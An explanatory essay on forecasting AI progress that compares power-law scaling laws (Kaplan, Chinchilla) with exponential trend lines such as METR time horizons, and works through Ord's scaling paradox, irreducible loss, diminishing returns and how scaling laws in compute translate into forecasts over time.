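# Comparing power-law and exponential models of AI progress, and what makes one more optimistic

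## Power laws, exponentials and the quantities they connect

Most quantitative forecasts of AI progress are made by fitting a curve to several years of measurements and extending it. Two kinds of curve are especially common. Scaling laws relate an AI model's performance to the resources spent on training it, and the best-known ones are power laws. Trend lines relate some measure of AI to time, and many are exponentials, in which the quantity doubles every time a fixed number of months passes.

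A forecaster who relies on an exponential may not be more optimistic about AI than one who relies on a power law. Here, "optimistic" means expecting faster progress, whether or not that progress would do anyone good. Every growing exponential eventually overtakes every power law of the same variable, but it is unclear whether this matters for the forecasts people actually make. To explain why, this section looks first at the formulas and then at the quantities that go into them.

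### Five growth laws

A growth law is a formula for how an output variable, the quantity we want to predict, changes with an input variable, such as time or money spent.

In a power law, y = a·x^k, multiplying x by a fixed factor multiplies y by a fixed factor. For example, if y = 3x², each doubling of x quadruples y, so x values of 1, 2, 4 and 8 give y values of 3, 12, 48 and 192. If k is negative, y falls as x rises. Taking logarithms of both sides gives log y = log a + k·log x, so a power law is a straight line with slope k on a log-log plot, where equal distances along either axis represent equal multiples.

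In exponential growth, y = a·e^(rx), adding a fixed amount to x multiplies y by a fixed factor. With y = 3·2^x (so that r is ln 2, about 0.69), x = 0, 1, 2, 3 gives y = 3, 6, 12, 24. The curve is a straight line on a semi-log plot, which has a logarithmic vertical axis and an ordinary horizontal one. If x is time, y doubles every 0.69/r units. Exponential growth can be slow. Savings at 1% interest, for example, grow exponentially and take about 70 years to double.

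Logarithmic returns, y = a + b·log x, are the inverse of exponential growth. Multiplying the input by a fixed factor adds a fixed amount to the output. If y is ten times the base-10 logarithm of x, inputs of 10, 100 and 1,000 give outputs of 10, 20 and 30. Like an exponential, the graph is a straight line on semi-log paper, but with the logarithmic scale on the horizontal axis.

A logistic curve, y = K/(1 + e^(−r(x − m))), starts out nearly exponential and levels off at a ceiling K, with its midpoint at x = m. With K = 100, m = 10 and r = ln 2, the values at x = 0, 1, 2 are roughly 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, which looks like doubling. At x = 10, 11, 12, 13 they are roughly 50, 67, 80, 89. On a semi-log plot, the curve starts as a nearly straight line and then bends until it is almost flat. Plotting the logarithm of y/(K − y) against x makes the whole curve a straight line, but this requires already knowing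 the ceiling.

Hyperbolic growth is faster than any of these. Its simplest formula is y = a/(T − t), where T is the date at which y becomes infinite. With a = 10 and T = 10, y reaches 1, 2, 4 and 8 at t = 0, 5, 7.5 and 8.75, so each doubling takes half as long as the one before. The curve bends upwards even on semi-log paper, but it is straight on log-log paper if the horizontal axis shows the time left until T. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity. People who use such a formula typically think it will stop matching reality before T.

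### An exponential wins in the end, and the end can be far off

In an appendix, Ord ranks many kinds of growth over time. Logarithmic growth is near the bottom, followed by powers of t, e^t, double and triple exponentials, and then laws that become infinite at a finite date. Even t^1000, the highest power he lists, ranks below e^t.

A growing exponential eventually overtakes any power law because its proportional growth rate doesn't decline. At time t, the power law t^k grows at a proportional rate of k/t, which shrinks as t increases, while the exponential e^(rt) always grows at rate r. However large k is, k/t falls below r once t passes k/r, and from then on the ratio of the exponential to the power law increases without limit. Likewise, a falling exponential such as e^(−t) eventually drops below every falling power law.

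So much of the common belief is simply correct. But consider how the race between t^10 and 2^t goes.

| t | t^10 | 2^t |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1,024 | 4 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 1,024 |
| 30 | 5.9 × 10^14 | 1.1 × 10^9 |
| 58 | 4.3 × 10^17 | 2.9 × 10^17 |
| 59 | 5.1 × 10^17 | 5.8 × 10^17 |
| 100 | 1.0 × 10^20 | 1.3 × 10^30 |

The exponential is larger at t = 1, but the power law overtakes it at about t = 1.08 and stays larger until about t = 58.8. The ratio between them peaks near t = 14.4, where the power law is about 18 million times as large. After that, the exponential has the higher percentage growth rate, but it takes another 44 units of time to catch up. If t counts years, the power law is the bolder forecast for someone who cares about the next two or three decades.

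The wait can be much longer. For e^t to pass t^1000 for good, t has to reach about 9,100.

### What AI forecasts measure

Compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train or run an AI system, counted in FLOP (floating-point operations). Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues estimate in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) that training a language model takes about six operations per parameter per token. Parameters are the model's adjustable numbers, and tokens are the word fragments in which it processes text. By that rule, training a model with a billion parameters on 20 billion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10^20 FLOP.

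Effective compute is compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency from better algorithms. For example, a new training method that reaches the same performance with a third of the operations has the same effect as tripling the hardware. In the Google DeepMind report *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) multiply three yearly factors: 1.5 for the computing power that a dollar buys, 2.5 for growing investment and 3 for algorithms. They round the product, 11.25, down to tenfold growth a year and warn that each factor is uncertain. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) also uses a multiplier for algorithms to convert training compute into effective compute.

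Loss measures a model's prediction error on held-out text (text it did not see in training). The model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and the loss is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability it assigned to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of 5% would have a loss of about 3, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of 0. Progress therefore appears as a falling curve when loss is plotted.

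The time horizon comes from METR, a research group in Berkeley that tests AI models. It is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that an AI agent completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, paid experts are first timed on the tasks to show how long each takes a person. The agent then attempts the same tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR fits a logistic curve to the agent's successes and failures and finds the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. A two-hour time horizon therefore describes the difficulty of the tasks rather than how long the agent works. The agent is usually several times faster than a person on the tasks it gets right.

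Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists some of the results: about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026. On ordinary graph paper with the 12-hour mark 20 centimetres up, GPT-4 would be about a millimetre above the axis and GPT-3.5 would be practically on it. METR's chart instead uses a logarithmic vertical axis, so a straight line on it represents exponential growth, as Lee notes. The highest values are uncertain. METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 runs from 5 to 66 hours, and since May 2026 METR has warned that its current tasks cannot give reliable values above 16 hours. The problem remained in November 2026, when METR published an update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving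 rapidly*, whose full title adds that those capabilities are getting harder to measure.

Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, uses nearly 40 benchmarks (standard tests for AI models) to estimate a single score for each model, called the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Epoch set the scale by convention, assigning 130 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, and 150 to GPT-5, released in August 2025. Differences between scores are meaningful but ratios are not, so GPT-5's 15% higher score doesn't mean it is 15% more capable.

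### The same claims, sorted by variable

With these definitions one can sort some well-known claims about AI by what goes in and what comes out.

| Claim | Input variable | Output variable | Form |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Loss falls as training compute grows | compute | loss | power law |
| The largest training runs use about four times more compute each year | time | compute | exponential |
| The time horizon has doubled about every seven months since 2019 | time | time horizon | exponential |
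| The highest ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024 | time | ECI | straight line |

The first claim is the central finding of Kaplan and colleagues, who report a small exponent. Several sources support the second. Genewein and colleagues put the growth at about fourfold a year over the last decade, and *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives an estimate of 4.1. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* (2026) reports a doubling every five to six months from 2010 to 2024, which is similar, since two doublings a year make a factor of four.

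The seven-month doubling time comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), which adds that the trend may have sped up since 2024. Epoch AI sees a 40% acceleration in the same data, starting in October 2024, so seven months is probably too long for recent models. Epoch AI also estimates that the ECI slope rose from about 8 points a year before April 2024 to about 15 afterwards. The 14 points in the table are its figure for the period since the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer.

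The power law is the only row in the table that relates loss to compute. Every other row has time as its input. Compute is also the output of the second row, so one could combine the first two rows to calculate how loss changes with time, but neither row gives that result. The last two rows both describe the frontier of AI over overlapping years, yet one is an exponential and the other is a straight line.

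Power laws and exponentials are easy to confuse partly because their charts look alike. Kaplan and colleagues plot loss on log-log axes, where a power law appears as a straight line, and METR plots time horizons on semi-log axes, where an exponential does. Readers have to check the axis labels to tell that the two lines represent different relationships between different quantities.

### The naive argument

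The reasoning behind the natural answer goes like this:

1. One forecast rests on a power law.
2. The other forecast rests on an exponential.
3. Exponentials outgrow power laws.
4. So the second forecast is more optimistic than the first.

Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* interprets the log-log plots of 2020 as power laws with small exponents and poor returns, though many people regard those plots as evidence of how well language models scale. *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence* treats AI as a case of humanity failing to understand the exponential function. It extends the seven-month doubling to 2030 and projects systems with roughly 5,000 times the capability of GPT-4 and 200 times that of GPT-5. A reader of both may well come away thinking that the first predicts slow progress and the second fast progress, and that the choice of curve explains the difference.

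As it stands, though, the argument is not valid. Line 4 follows only with the help of two premises that usually go unstated:

- The two laws have the same input variable and the same output variable.
- The dates of interest lie beyond the point where the exponential crosses the power law for good.

The two sets of plots have different horizontal axes. Forethought's essay plots loss against resources such as compute, while the other work plots capability, measured by the length of tasks a system can complete, against calendar year. The theorem comparing x^k with e^(rx) uses the same x in both, so it doesn't apply to a loss that depends on compute and a task length that depends on the date. This difference is easy to miss because compute has risen over time for so long. For example, *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that much of the algorithmic progress researchers have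 measured as a function of time may depend on the growth of compute.

The second premise can fail even when the variables match. Line 3 describes the long run and gives no date for the crossing. It holds both for an exponential that grows by 1% a year and for one that doubles every seven months. Finding the crossing requires the constants in both formulas. For t^10 and 2^t, it is near t = 59. An extrapolation to 2030 covers only a few years, so it may end before the crossing.

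Line 4 could still be true, since a bad argument can have a true conclusion. The forecast that began as a power law may still turn out to be the slower one when both are plotted on the same axes. Genewein and colleagues think that continued exponential growth in effective compute could produce anything from linear to exponential growth in the capabilities of the best AI systems.

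## What scaling laws say about returns to compute

The power law that links loss to compute is based on work by two groups, one mainly at OpenAI in 2020 and one at DeepMind in 2022. Both trained many models of different sizes and fitted formulas to the results. The formulas differ in one constant term, and much of the disagreement about returns to compute comes from that difference.

### The law of 2020

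Kaplan and colleagues trained transformers, the kind of neural network behind almost all current language models, with anything from 768 to 1.5 billion parameters. For models of the best size for their budget, with enough data, the loss followed

L = (C_c / C)^0.050

where C is training compute and C_c is a constant, about 2.7 × 10^28 FLOP. Ten times the compute multiplies the loss by 10^(−0.05), or 0.89, which is a reduction of 11%. Twice the compute takes off a little over 3%. There were similar laws for the number of parameters (exponent 0.076) and the number of training tokens (0.095).

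These exponents are small, but the law became influential because it lets laboratories predict the loss of a large model before paying to train it. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) points out that the law holds over many orders of magnitude, so laboratories can make the prediction from small models that are cheap to train. According to *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026), OpenAI did this for GPT-4 by fitting a curve to models that used at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute, and accurately predicted its final loss on an internal codebase.

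Kaplan and colleagues didn't expect the line to stay straight indefinitely, because text is partly unpredictable and no model can reach a loss of zero. Two of their own laws also eventually contradict each other, when the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows for the amount of text used. They estimated that this would happen at just under 10^24 FLOP and a loss of about 1.7, but warned that these numbers could be off by an order of magnitude. That much compute was far beyond the runs in their study, but GPT-4 has since passed that estimate, using roughly 2 × 10^25 FLOP.

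### Chinchilla and the irreducible loss

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and fitted a formula with separate terms for model size and data:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values are E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. E is the irreducible loss, which would remain even with an infinitely large model and unlimited data. It remains because several next words are plausible at most points in a text, and even a perfect predictor can only give each its true probability. The A term is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the B term is the loss added by finite training data.

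DeepMind's earlier model Gopher had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, so the formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.052 + 0.251 = 1.993. Most of the avoidable loss came from too little data. DeepMind then used the same compute to train Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The formula gives it a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163 = 1.936. Chinchilla beat Gopher on a wide range of tests, even though its loss by the formula was only 0.057 lower.

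For a tenfold increase in compute, Kaplan and colleagues recommended making the model 5.5 times larger and the dataset 1.8 times larger, while Hoffmann and colleagues recommended making each about 3.2 times larger. The best model size grows as C^0.73 in the earlier work and as roughly C^0.50 in the later, where C is compute.

Most of this gap came from differences in method. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, attribute it to the 2020 team using small models and not counting the embedding parameters, which store the vocabulary. When they simulated the Chinchilla study under those conditions, they got coefficients close to Kaplan's. *Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (2024) reproduced the 2020 setup and then made one change at a time. Counting the compute of the model's last layer lowered the exponent to 0.70, then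 correcting the warm-up phase at the start of training lowered it to 0.60, and then tuning the optimizer lowered it to 0.52.

Chinchilla's own numbers also needed correction. *Chinchilla Scaling* (Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues, 2024) reconstructed the data from the paper's plots and found that the fitting program had stopped too early, that rounding the published constants had biased the formula's predictions, and that the confidence intervals were implausibly narrow. Intervals that narrow would have required over 600,000 experiments, and the team probably ran fewer than 500. *Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) extracted the points from the figure again and got an interval for the model-size exponent more than forty times wider than the published one. The refit in *Chinchilla Scaling* agreed with the original paper's other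 two methods, so the advice on model size still stands. But the worked numbers in this section use the published constants, so they are only illustrations.

### Where the laws stand now

The method still predicts well within its domain. *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models* (2026) fitted a law for a quite different architecture, whose units communicate in discrete pulses. It predicted a loss of 2.74 for a run with ten times the compute of any in the fit, and the actual loss was 2.76. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) compared how well power laws and decaying exponentials describe the loss. When the amount of data varied, the best power laws had squared errors 50 to 100 times smaller than those of the best exponentials.

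Researchers have also made some progress in explaining why the exponents have the values they do. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) predicts the data exponent using only measurements of how quickly uncertainty about the next token falls as the context gets longer and how quickly the correlation between two tokens fades with the distance between them. The observed learning curves are consistent with the prediction.

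There is less evidence outside that domain. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), an essay based on practical experience of training models, argues that clear scaling laws exist only for model size, a fixed distribution of pretraining data and the loss on held-out text from the same distribution. "Scaling" in the industry now also covers data quality, reinforcement learning (training by reward) and the length of a model's reasoning. Some researchers are fitting laws to these too. In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which uses very small models, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rises from about 20% for a model with 50 million parameters to about 28% for one with 680 million.

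Developers also deliberately depart from the Chinchilla rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens per parameter. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses that this ratio is optimal only for minimising training loss on a fixed training budget. A smaller model trained on far more data is cheaper to run afterwards.

### Ord's scaling paradox

Toby Ord argues in *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, January 2025) that returns to compute are poor. Part of his evidence comes from Kaplan's plots. On the compute plot, the loss falls from 6 to 3 as compute rises a millionfold. The exponent of 0.05 gives the same result, since halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 = 1,048,576 times the compute.

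Because a lower loss is better, Ord defines accuracy as 1/loss. Accuracy then grows as the 20th root of compute, so compute grows as the 20th power of accuracy: C = k·a^20. The power is 11 for data and 13 for parameters. Computer scientists often call a problem tractable if the resources it needs grow as a power of its size and intractable if they grow exponentially, but the powers they have in mind are rarely above 3.

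On this view, better algorithms help little, because they reduce the constant k but leave the exponent of 20 unchanged. Ord cites an estimate that they cut the compute needed by a factor of about three each year.

The arithmetic is right, but the million-fold figure is sensitive to the exponent. Kaplan and colleagues got an exponent of 0.057 before they corrected for batch size, which means halving the loss would take about 190,000 times the compute.

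The claim about algorithms is shakier, and Chinchilla itself is a counterexample. If a laboratory had kept following the 2020 advice, its data would have grown only as C^0.27. Under Chinchilla's formula, its data penalty would then shrink as C^(−0.076), because 0.27 × 0.28 is about 0.076, and this penalty would dominate at large scale. With the better split, both penalties shrink as C^(−0.15), so changing the recipe roughly doubled an exponent without new hardware. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* likewise finds that the compute saved by switching between the two recipes depends on the size of the run. Still, this was a single correction of a mistake, and Ord's description may well fit most other improvements.

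Ord thinks AI progress has been impressive per year but poor per unit of resources. Quadrupling the size of training runs every year is a remarkable feat of logistics, but he would count it as a cost. On his account, scaling laws excited people like Ilya Sutskever and Dario Amodei because a big company could still afford a run thousands of times larger than any before it, and the result might be worth far more than it cost. He adds that financial returns could grow much faster than any technical measure of quality.

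### Does Chinchilla scale worse than a power law?

Ord also thinks that returns to compute are, if anything, worse under Chinchilla. Its curve of loss against compute flattens slightly on log-log axes instead of staying straight, so each further improvement takes more compute than a power law would require.

For the total loss, this is correct. To see where the bend comes from, take the rule that compute is about 6·N·D and choose the N and D that minimise the loss for each budget. N then grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and D as C^(α/(α+β)). Put these back into the formula, and both penalties shrink at the same rate:

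L = E + K·C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α+β)

With the published constants, κ is 0.34 × 0.28 / 0.62, or about 0.154, and K is about 1,070. Subtracting E from both sides leaves the reducible loss, which is an exact power law and therefore a straight line on log-log axes. The total loss curves on those axes only because it includes the constant E.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss, Kaplan's law | Loss, Chinchilla's law | Reducible part of Chinchilla's loss |
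| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^18 | 3.32 | 3.54 | 1.85 |
| 10^20 | 2.64 | 2.60 | 0.91 |
| 10^22 | 2.10 | 2.14 | 0.45 |
| 10^24 | 1.66 | 1.91 | 0.22 |
| 10^26 | 1.32 | 1.80 | 0.11 |

The two groups used different text and counted parameters differently, so the columns are not strictly comparable, but their losses nearly coincide between 10^20 and 10^22 FLOP. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) plots the two laws together and also reports similar slopes in the middle, with strong divergence below about 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP and above 10^22. In the last two rows, Kaplan's law gives losses below Chinchilla's floor of 1.69.

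The table also shows why one group can report an exponent of 0.05 while another's formula implies 0.154. The slope of Chinchilla's total loss on log-log axes is 0.054 at 10^20 FLOP and 0.018 at 10^24, while the reducible loss falls at 0.154 throughout. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* surveys the literature and finds that nearly every study gets about 0.05 if it fits a pure power law with no floor, and that Chinchilla's own data give the same exponent. According to *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, leaving out the floor can easily make an exponent less than half its correct value.

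Halving the reducible loss therefore takes about 91 times as much compute, rather than a million times. If we define accuracy as the reciprocal of the reducible loss, the compute needed grows as the 6.5th power of accuracy. That exponent is much lower than 20 but still well above 3, so the paradox remains in a milder form.

I would not rely too much on the straightness, however, because nobody observes E directly. It is one of five fitted numbers, and an extra constant gives any curve more freedom to match the data. *Predict before you train* (2026) uses the same formula to study models for particle physics. The true floor there must be above zero, but the data could not determine its value, and the fit put it close to zero. Hoffmann and colleagues also report some curvature in how the best model size grows with compute, which a constant floor cannot explain.

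### Which loss should count as progress?

Total loss has the advantage that forecasters can measure it without estimating a floor. For some purposes, unavoidable errors also matter as much as avoidable ones. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) considers a firm whose task requires a loss below the floor. No amount of scaling will reach that loss, so the firm has to redefine the task.

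Total loss is an odd measure of how much a model has learned, though. Under Chinchilla's law, a perfect predictor would have an accuracy of 1/1.69, or 0.59, by Ord's definition. A well-proportioned model with GPT-4's compute would have a loss of about 1.83 and an accuracy of 0.55, which is 92% of the maximum. A model with a loss of 3 could never halve it, because 1.5 is below the floor of 1.69, so the 20th power cannot hold for even one more halving.

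Kaplan and colleagues themselves used a thought experiment to argue for the reducible loss. If someone added random tokens to every text, a model's loss would rise by a constant even though the model was no worse at language. They suggested that the distance from this "noise floor" would be a more meaningful measure, and that even a small decrease in it might mean a significant improvement in quality. A comment on *A quick note on AI scaling asymptotes* points to some evidence for this from other generative models. When researchers adapted those models to classification, performance kept improving as the loss approached its floor.

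Ord notes that GPT-3 and GPT-4 each used about 70 times as much compute as the model before, and he thinks anyone would hope for a perceptible improvement from such an increase. Under Chinchilla's law, if GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-4 had all used the best split of size and data, the total loss would have fallen by 11% and then 6%, from 2.21 to 1.96 to 1.83. The reducible loss would have roughly halved each time, from 0.52 to 0.27 to 0.14. The halving fits the large differences people noticed between these models better than the small percentage falls in total loss do.

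I think the reducible loss is the better choice for judging how far a model has come, but it still gives every token the same weight. *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* argues that a model of ordinary web text must learn a great deal about forum styles and celebrity gossip before it gets to nontrivial mathematics. Some of the remaining reducible loss therefore comes from things no one cares about, and how the rest relates to useful ability is a separate question.

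### Three meanings of "diminishing returns"

People who talk about diminishing returns to compute may have any of three claims in mind.

Scaling laws are power laws with a small exponent, so returns to compute diminish, as Kaplan and colleagues stated in 2020.

Returns could also be logarithmic. Ord's example is OpenAI's charts for its reasoning model o1, whose accuracy on AIME, a hard mathematics competition for high-school students, rose roughly in a straight line against the logarithm of compute. In the long run, logarithmic returns grow more slowly than any rising power law, but the two may be hard to tell apart over the range that anyone can test. For example, a quantity that grows as C^0.05, where C is compute, doubles over a millionfold increase in compute. After a thousandfold increase, which is halfway on a logarithmic scale, it is 1.41 times its starting value, while a logarithmic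 curve with the same endpoints would be at 1.5 times.

The remaining claim is that results have been worse than the fitted law predicts, which would be news. In November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner discussed a Bloomberg report that a new OpenAI model had missed its targets and that three leading companies were seeing diminishing returns. In the comments under Econlib's *The importance of diminishing returns*, the pseudonymous essayist Gwern replied that returns had diminished from the start, and that researchers had quantified this extensively and used the power laws to design their models. Gwern thought the important question was whether something had gone wrong beyond the predicted decline.

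*Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’*, on Gwern's site, defines diminishing returns as results worse than the known scaling laws predict when extrapolated. He had used the phrase in much the same way in *The Scaling Hypothesis*, which says that GPT-3 "did not run into diminishing or negative returns". That statement would be false if a small exponent were enough to count as diminishing returns.

The rumours of 2024 could not settle the question. Gwern suggested that the training runs might have failed, or that the companies might not yet have had the data centres for a real increase in scale. The models might also have predicted text as well as expected but disappointed on benchmarks, or done well on benchmarks but failed to impress users. Only some of these possibilities would be bad news for further scaling. The ECI frontier has kept rising by about 14 points a year since then, so there was no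 general stall. But companies were adding reasoning training over the same period, so the rise doesn't show whether pretraining stayed on its curve.

A fitted power law already includes diminishing returns to compute. A forecaster who extrapolates it and then lowers the result to account for diminishing returns counts them twice, unless there is evidence that models are performing worse than the law predicts.

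### Why progress continues anyway

If each improvement takes so much more compute, it is fair to ask why AI has kept improving. Lu (2026), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Scaling Laws in AI*, gives an answer that turns on what the C in the formula means. Lu calls it logical compute: the operations that a plain version of the model would require, with every part active and every number at the same precision. What a laboratory pays for is time, power and hardware. The two are linked by efficiency:

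energy used = logical compute / efficiency

Low-precision arithmetic, better software and models that activate only some of their parts at a time all raise efficiency. In Lu's account, these gains don't change the scaling law but reduce the resources needed to move along it. The law has also carried over from one generation of technology to the next because it isn't defined in terms of any particular hardware.

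With Chinchilla's exponent, halving the reducible loss takes 91 times the logical compute, or about 6.5 doublings. This requires 91 times the energy if efficiency stays the same, but no extra energy if engineers double efficiency 6.5 times. On this view, progress continues despite diminishing returns because efficiency has kept compounding.

Lu offers an interpretation but no new experiments, and part of the interpretation is true by definition. Any trick that achieves the same loss for less money counts as efficiency, so no such trick could count against the law. The choice of exponent also matters more than Lu acknowledges. Lu's formula for κ gives 0.154 with Chinchilla's constants, but the paper's chart of reducible loss uses 0.063. At 0.063, halving reducible loss takes about 60,000 times the compute, or nearly 16 doublings of efficiency.

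My larger doubt is that Lu assumes a roughly constant physical budget each year, to isolate the effect of efficiency, while actual budgets have grown rapidly. Genewein and colleagues estimate that growing investment adds more to effective compute each year than cheaper hardware does, and nearly as much as better algorithms do. Efficiency explains a good deal of the progress, but Ord is right that a large part of it came from higher spending.

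## Converting a law in compute into a law in time

A scaling law predicts the loss a model will reach with a given amount of compute, but not when, or whether, a laboratory will use that much compute. Turning the law into a forecast requires a second law for how compute changes over time, and the shape of the forecast depends on both.

### The exponent times the growth rate

Suppose that some output y is a power law in compute, y = a·C^k, and that compute grows exponentially from a starting value C₀, so that C = C₀·e^(gt). Putting the second formula into the first gives

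y = a·(C₀·e^(gt))^k = (a·C₀^k)·e^(kgt)

The factor in the last round brackets before e doesn't change with time, so y changes exponentially, at a rate equal to the exponent k times the growth rate of compute. Yearly factors are often easier to work with. If compute grows by a factor of G each year, y changes by a factor of G^k.

Kaplan and colleagues fitted an exponent of −0.05 for loss. If compute grows fourfold a year, the loss is multiplied each year by 4^(−0.05), or about 0.933, so it falls by about 6.7% a year and halves in ten years. Over those ten years compute grows by a factor of 4^10, or 1,048,576, which is exactly the increase that Ord's argument requires. This calculation assumes that compute can keep growing at that rate for ten years, which is uncertain.

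If a quantity follows a power law in compute, its doubling time is the doubling time of compute divided by the size of the exponent. If compute grows fourfold a year, it doubles every six months, so an exponent of 0.05 gives a doubling time of 0.5/0.05 = 10 years.

An exponential in time can also be converted into a power law in compute. If an output grows exponentially at rate r while compute grows exponentially at rate g, the output is a power law in compute with exponent r/g. METR's time horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, and compute doubled about every six months, so the exponent is about 6/7, or 0.86. Ten times the compute corresponds to a time horizon about seven times as long. A forecaster could therefore present METR's trend as a power law in compute, or Kaplan's law as an exponential in time, without changing any predicted values. Both compute and the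 time horizon grew over the same period, but this doesn't show that the extra compute caused the longer time horizons.

### Other combinations

Other pairs of laws give other shapes.

| Output against compute | Compute against time | Output against time | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| power law, C^k | exponential | exponential, at rate k·g | loss ∝ C^(−0.05), compute up 4× a year: loss falls 6.7% a year |
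| logarithmic returns | exponential | straight line | 10 points per tenfold increase, compute up 4× a year: 6 points a year |
| power law, C^k | polynomial, t^m | power law, t^(km) | loss ∝ C^(−0.05), compute ∝ t²: loss ∝ t^(−0.1) |
| logarithmic returns | polynomial, t^m | logarithmic in time | 10 points per tenfold increase, compute ∝ t²: 20 points each time t grows tenfold |
| power law plus a floor, E + K·C^(−κ) | exponential | exponential approach to the floor | Chinchilla's constants, compute up 4× a year: reducible loss falls 19% a year |

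The first and third rows use the same scaling law and differ only in how compute grows, so the exponential in the first row comes from the growth of compute. If compute grows as the square of time, halving the loss requires the total time to increase by a factor of 1,024. After ten years of such growth, the next halving would take about 10,000 years.

Logarithmic returns to compute give a straight line over time, like the ECI trend. If compute were the only thing that had changed, a rise of 14 points a year with compute growing fourfold a year would mean about 23 points for every tenfold increase in compute.

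When a scaling law includes a floor, the forecast depends on whether one tracks the reducible loss or the total loss. Under Chinchilla's constants, with compute growing fourfold each year, the reducible loss halves every 3.3 years. The total loss falls much more slowly. For a well-proportioned model with GPT-4's compute, it starts at about 1.83, and the first year of growth lowers it by about 1.5%, compared with 6.7% under Kaplan's law. Each later year lowers it by less, because the total can't fall below 1.69.

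### Where better algorithms enter

Better algorithms raise effective compute, which can replace physical compute in the scaling law. If physical compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms contribute a factor of three, effective compute grows twelvefold. The loss then falls by 11.7% a year and halves in 5.6 years rather than ten. The growth rates of compute and algorithmic efficiency add, and the exponent multiplies their sum.

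Ord's point that better algorithms help little, because they change the constant in the power law and not the exponent, holds for a single improvement. One threefold gain lowers the loss by about 5%, which brings the forecast forward by less than ten months. But a threefold gain every year shrinks the constant exponentially. In this example, the loss then falls about 80% faster than it would without those gains. Doubling the exponent would help only slightly more, making the loss halve in five years.

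The two kinds of improvement can also be hard to separate, because some methods, such as Chinchilla's split between model size and data, save more compute in larger runs. If the saving grows as C^s, effective compute grows as C^(1+s), and the exponent in the scaling law becomes k·(1+s). These gains depend partly on scale, so they might not continue at the same rate if compute stopped growing.

### Lu's race to efficiency

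Lu (2025), in *The Race to Efficiency*, puts time into a scaling law explicitly. As in the later paper on why scaling laws work so well, Lu holds a developer's yearly power use constant, while efficiency doubles γ times a year. Compute then accumulates year after year on top of what the developer spent in an initial year. Adding it all up gives

L(t) = L₀·(1 + (2^(γt) − 1)/(γ·ln 2))^(−κ)

where L₀ is the loss after the initial year, t is the number of years since then and κ is the scaling exponent. The large bracket counts compute in units of the initial year's amount. With one doubling a year, for example, three more years add about ten times as much compute as the initial year supplied.

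If efficiency never improves, the formula reduces to L₀·(1 + t)^(−κ), a power law in time. This is the table's polynomial case, in which compute grows linearly. If efficiency improves, the loss eventually falls in proportion to 2^(−κγt), where κγ is the same product of exponent and growth rate as before. With κ = 0.048 and two doublings a year, the long-run decline is 6.4% a year.

Lu's main example is a developer with 100,000 GPUs (the processors that do most AI training) who wants to lower the loss from 1.0 to 0.68. At a loss of 0.68, the model gives the correct next token a probability of about 50% on average. Without efficiency gains, reaching that loss would take about 3,000 more years on the same machines, or 300 million GPUs for one year. If efficiency doubles every two years, the historical pace of Moore's law, it would take about 20 years. A "hare" developer that starts with 150,000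 GPUs and doubles efficiency twice a year would get there in about five years, as would a "turtle" developer that starts with 10,000 GPUs and doubles efficiency three times a year.

The contrast between 3,000 years and 20 illustrates well how much the second growth law matters, but the specific dates are less reliable. Lu describes the turtle's pace as tripling each year, but the calculation uses three doublings, which is an eightfold gain. With actual tripling, the same formula gives about nine and a half years, so the turtle loses badly. The formula also omits irreducible loss. For the text that Hoffmann and colleagues used, the floor of 1.69 is above both the starting loss and the target, so no efficiency gain would help. Floors differ between datasets, but a 20-year forecast needs to include one.

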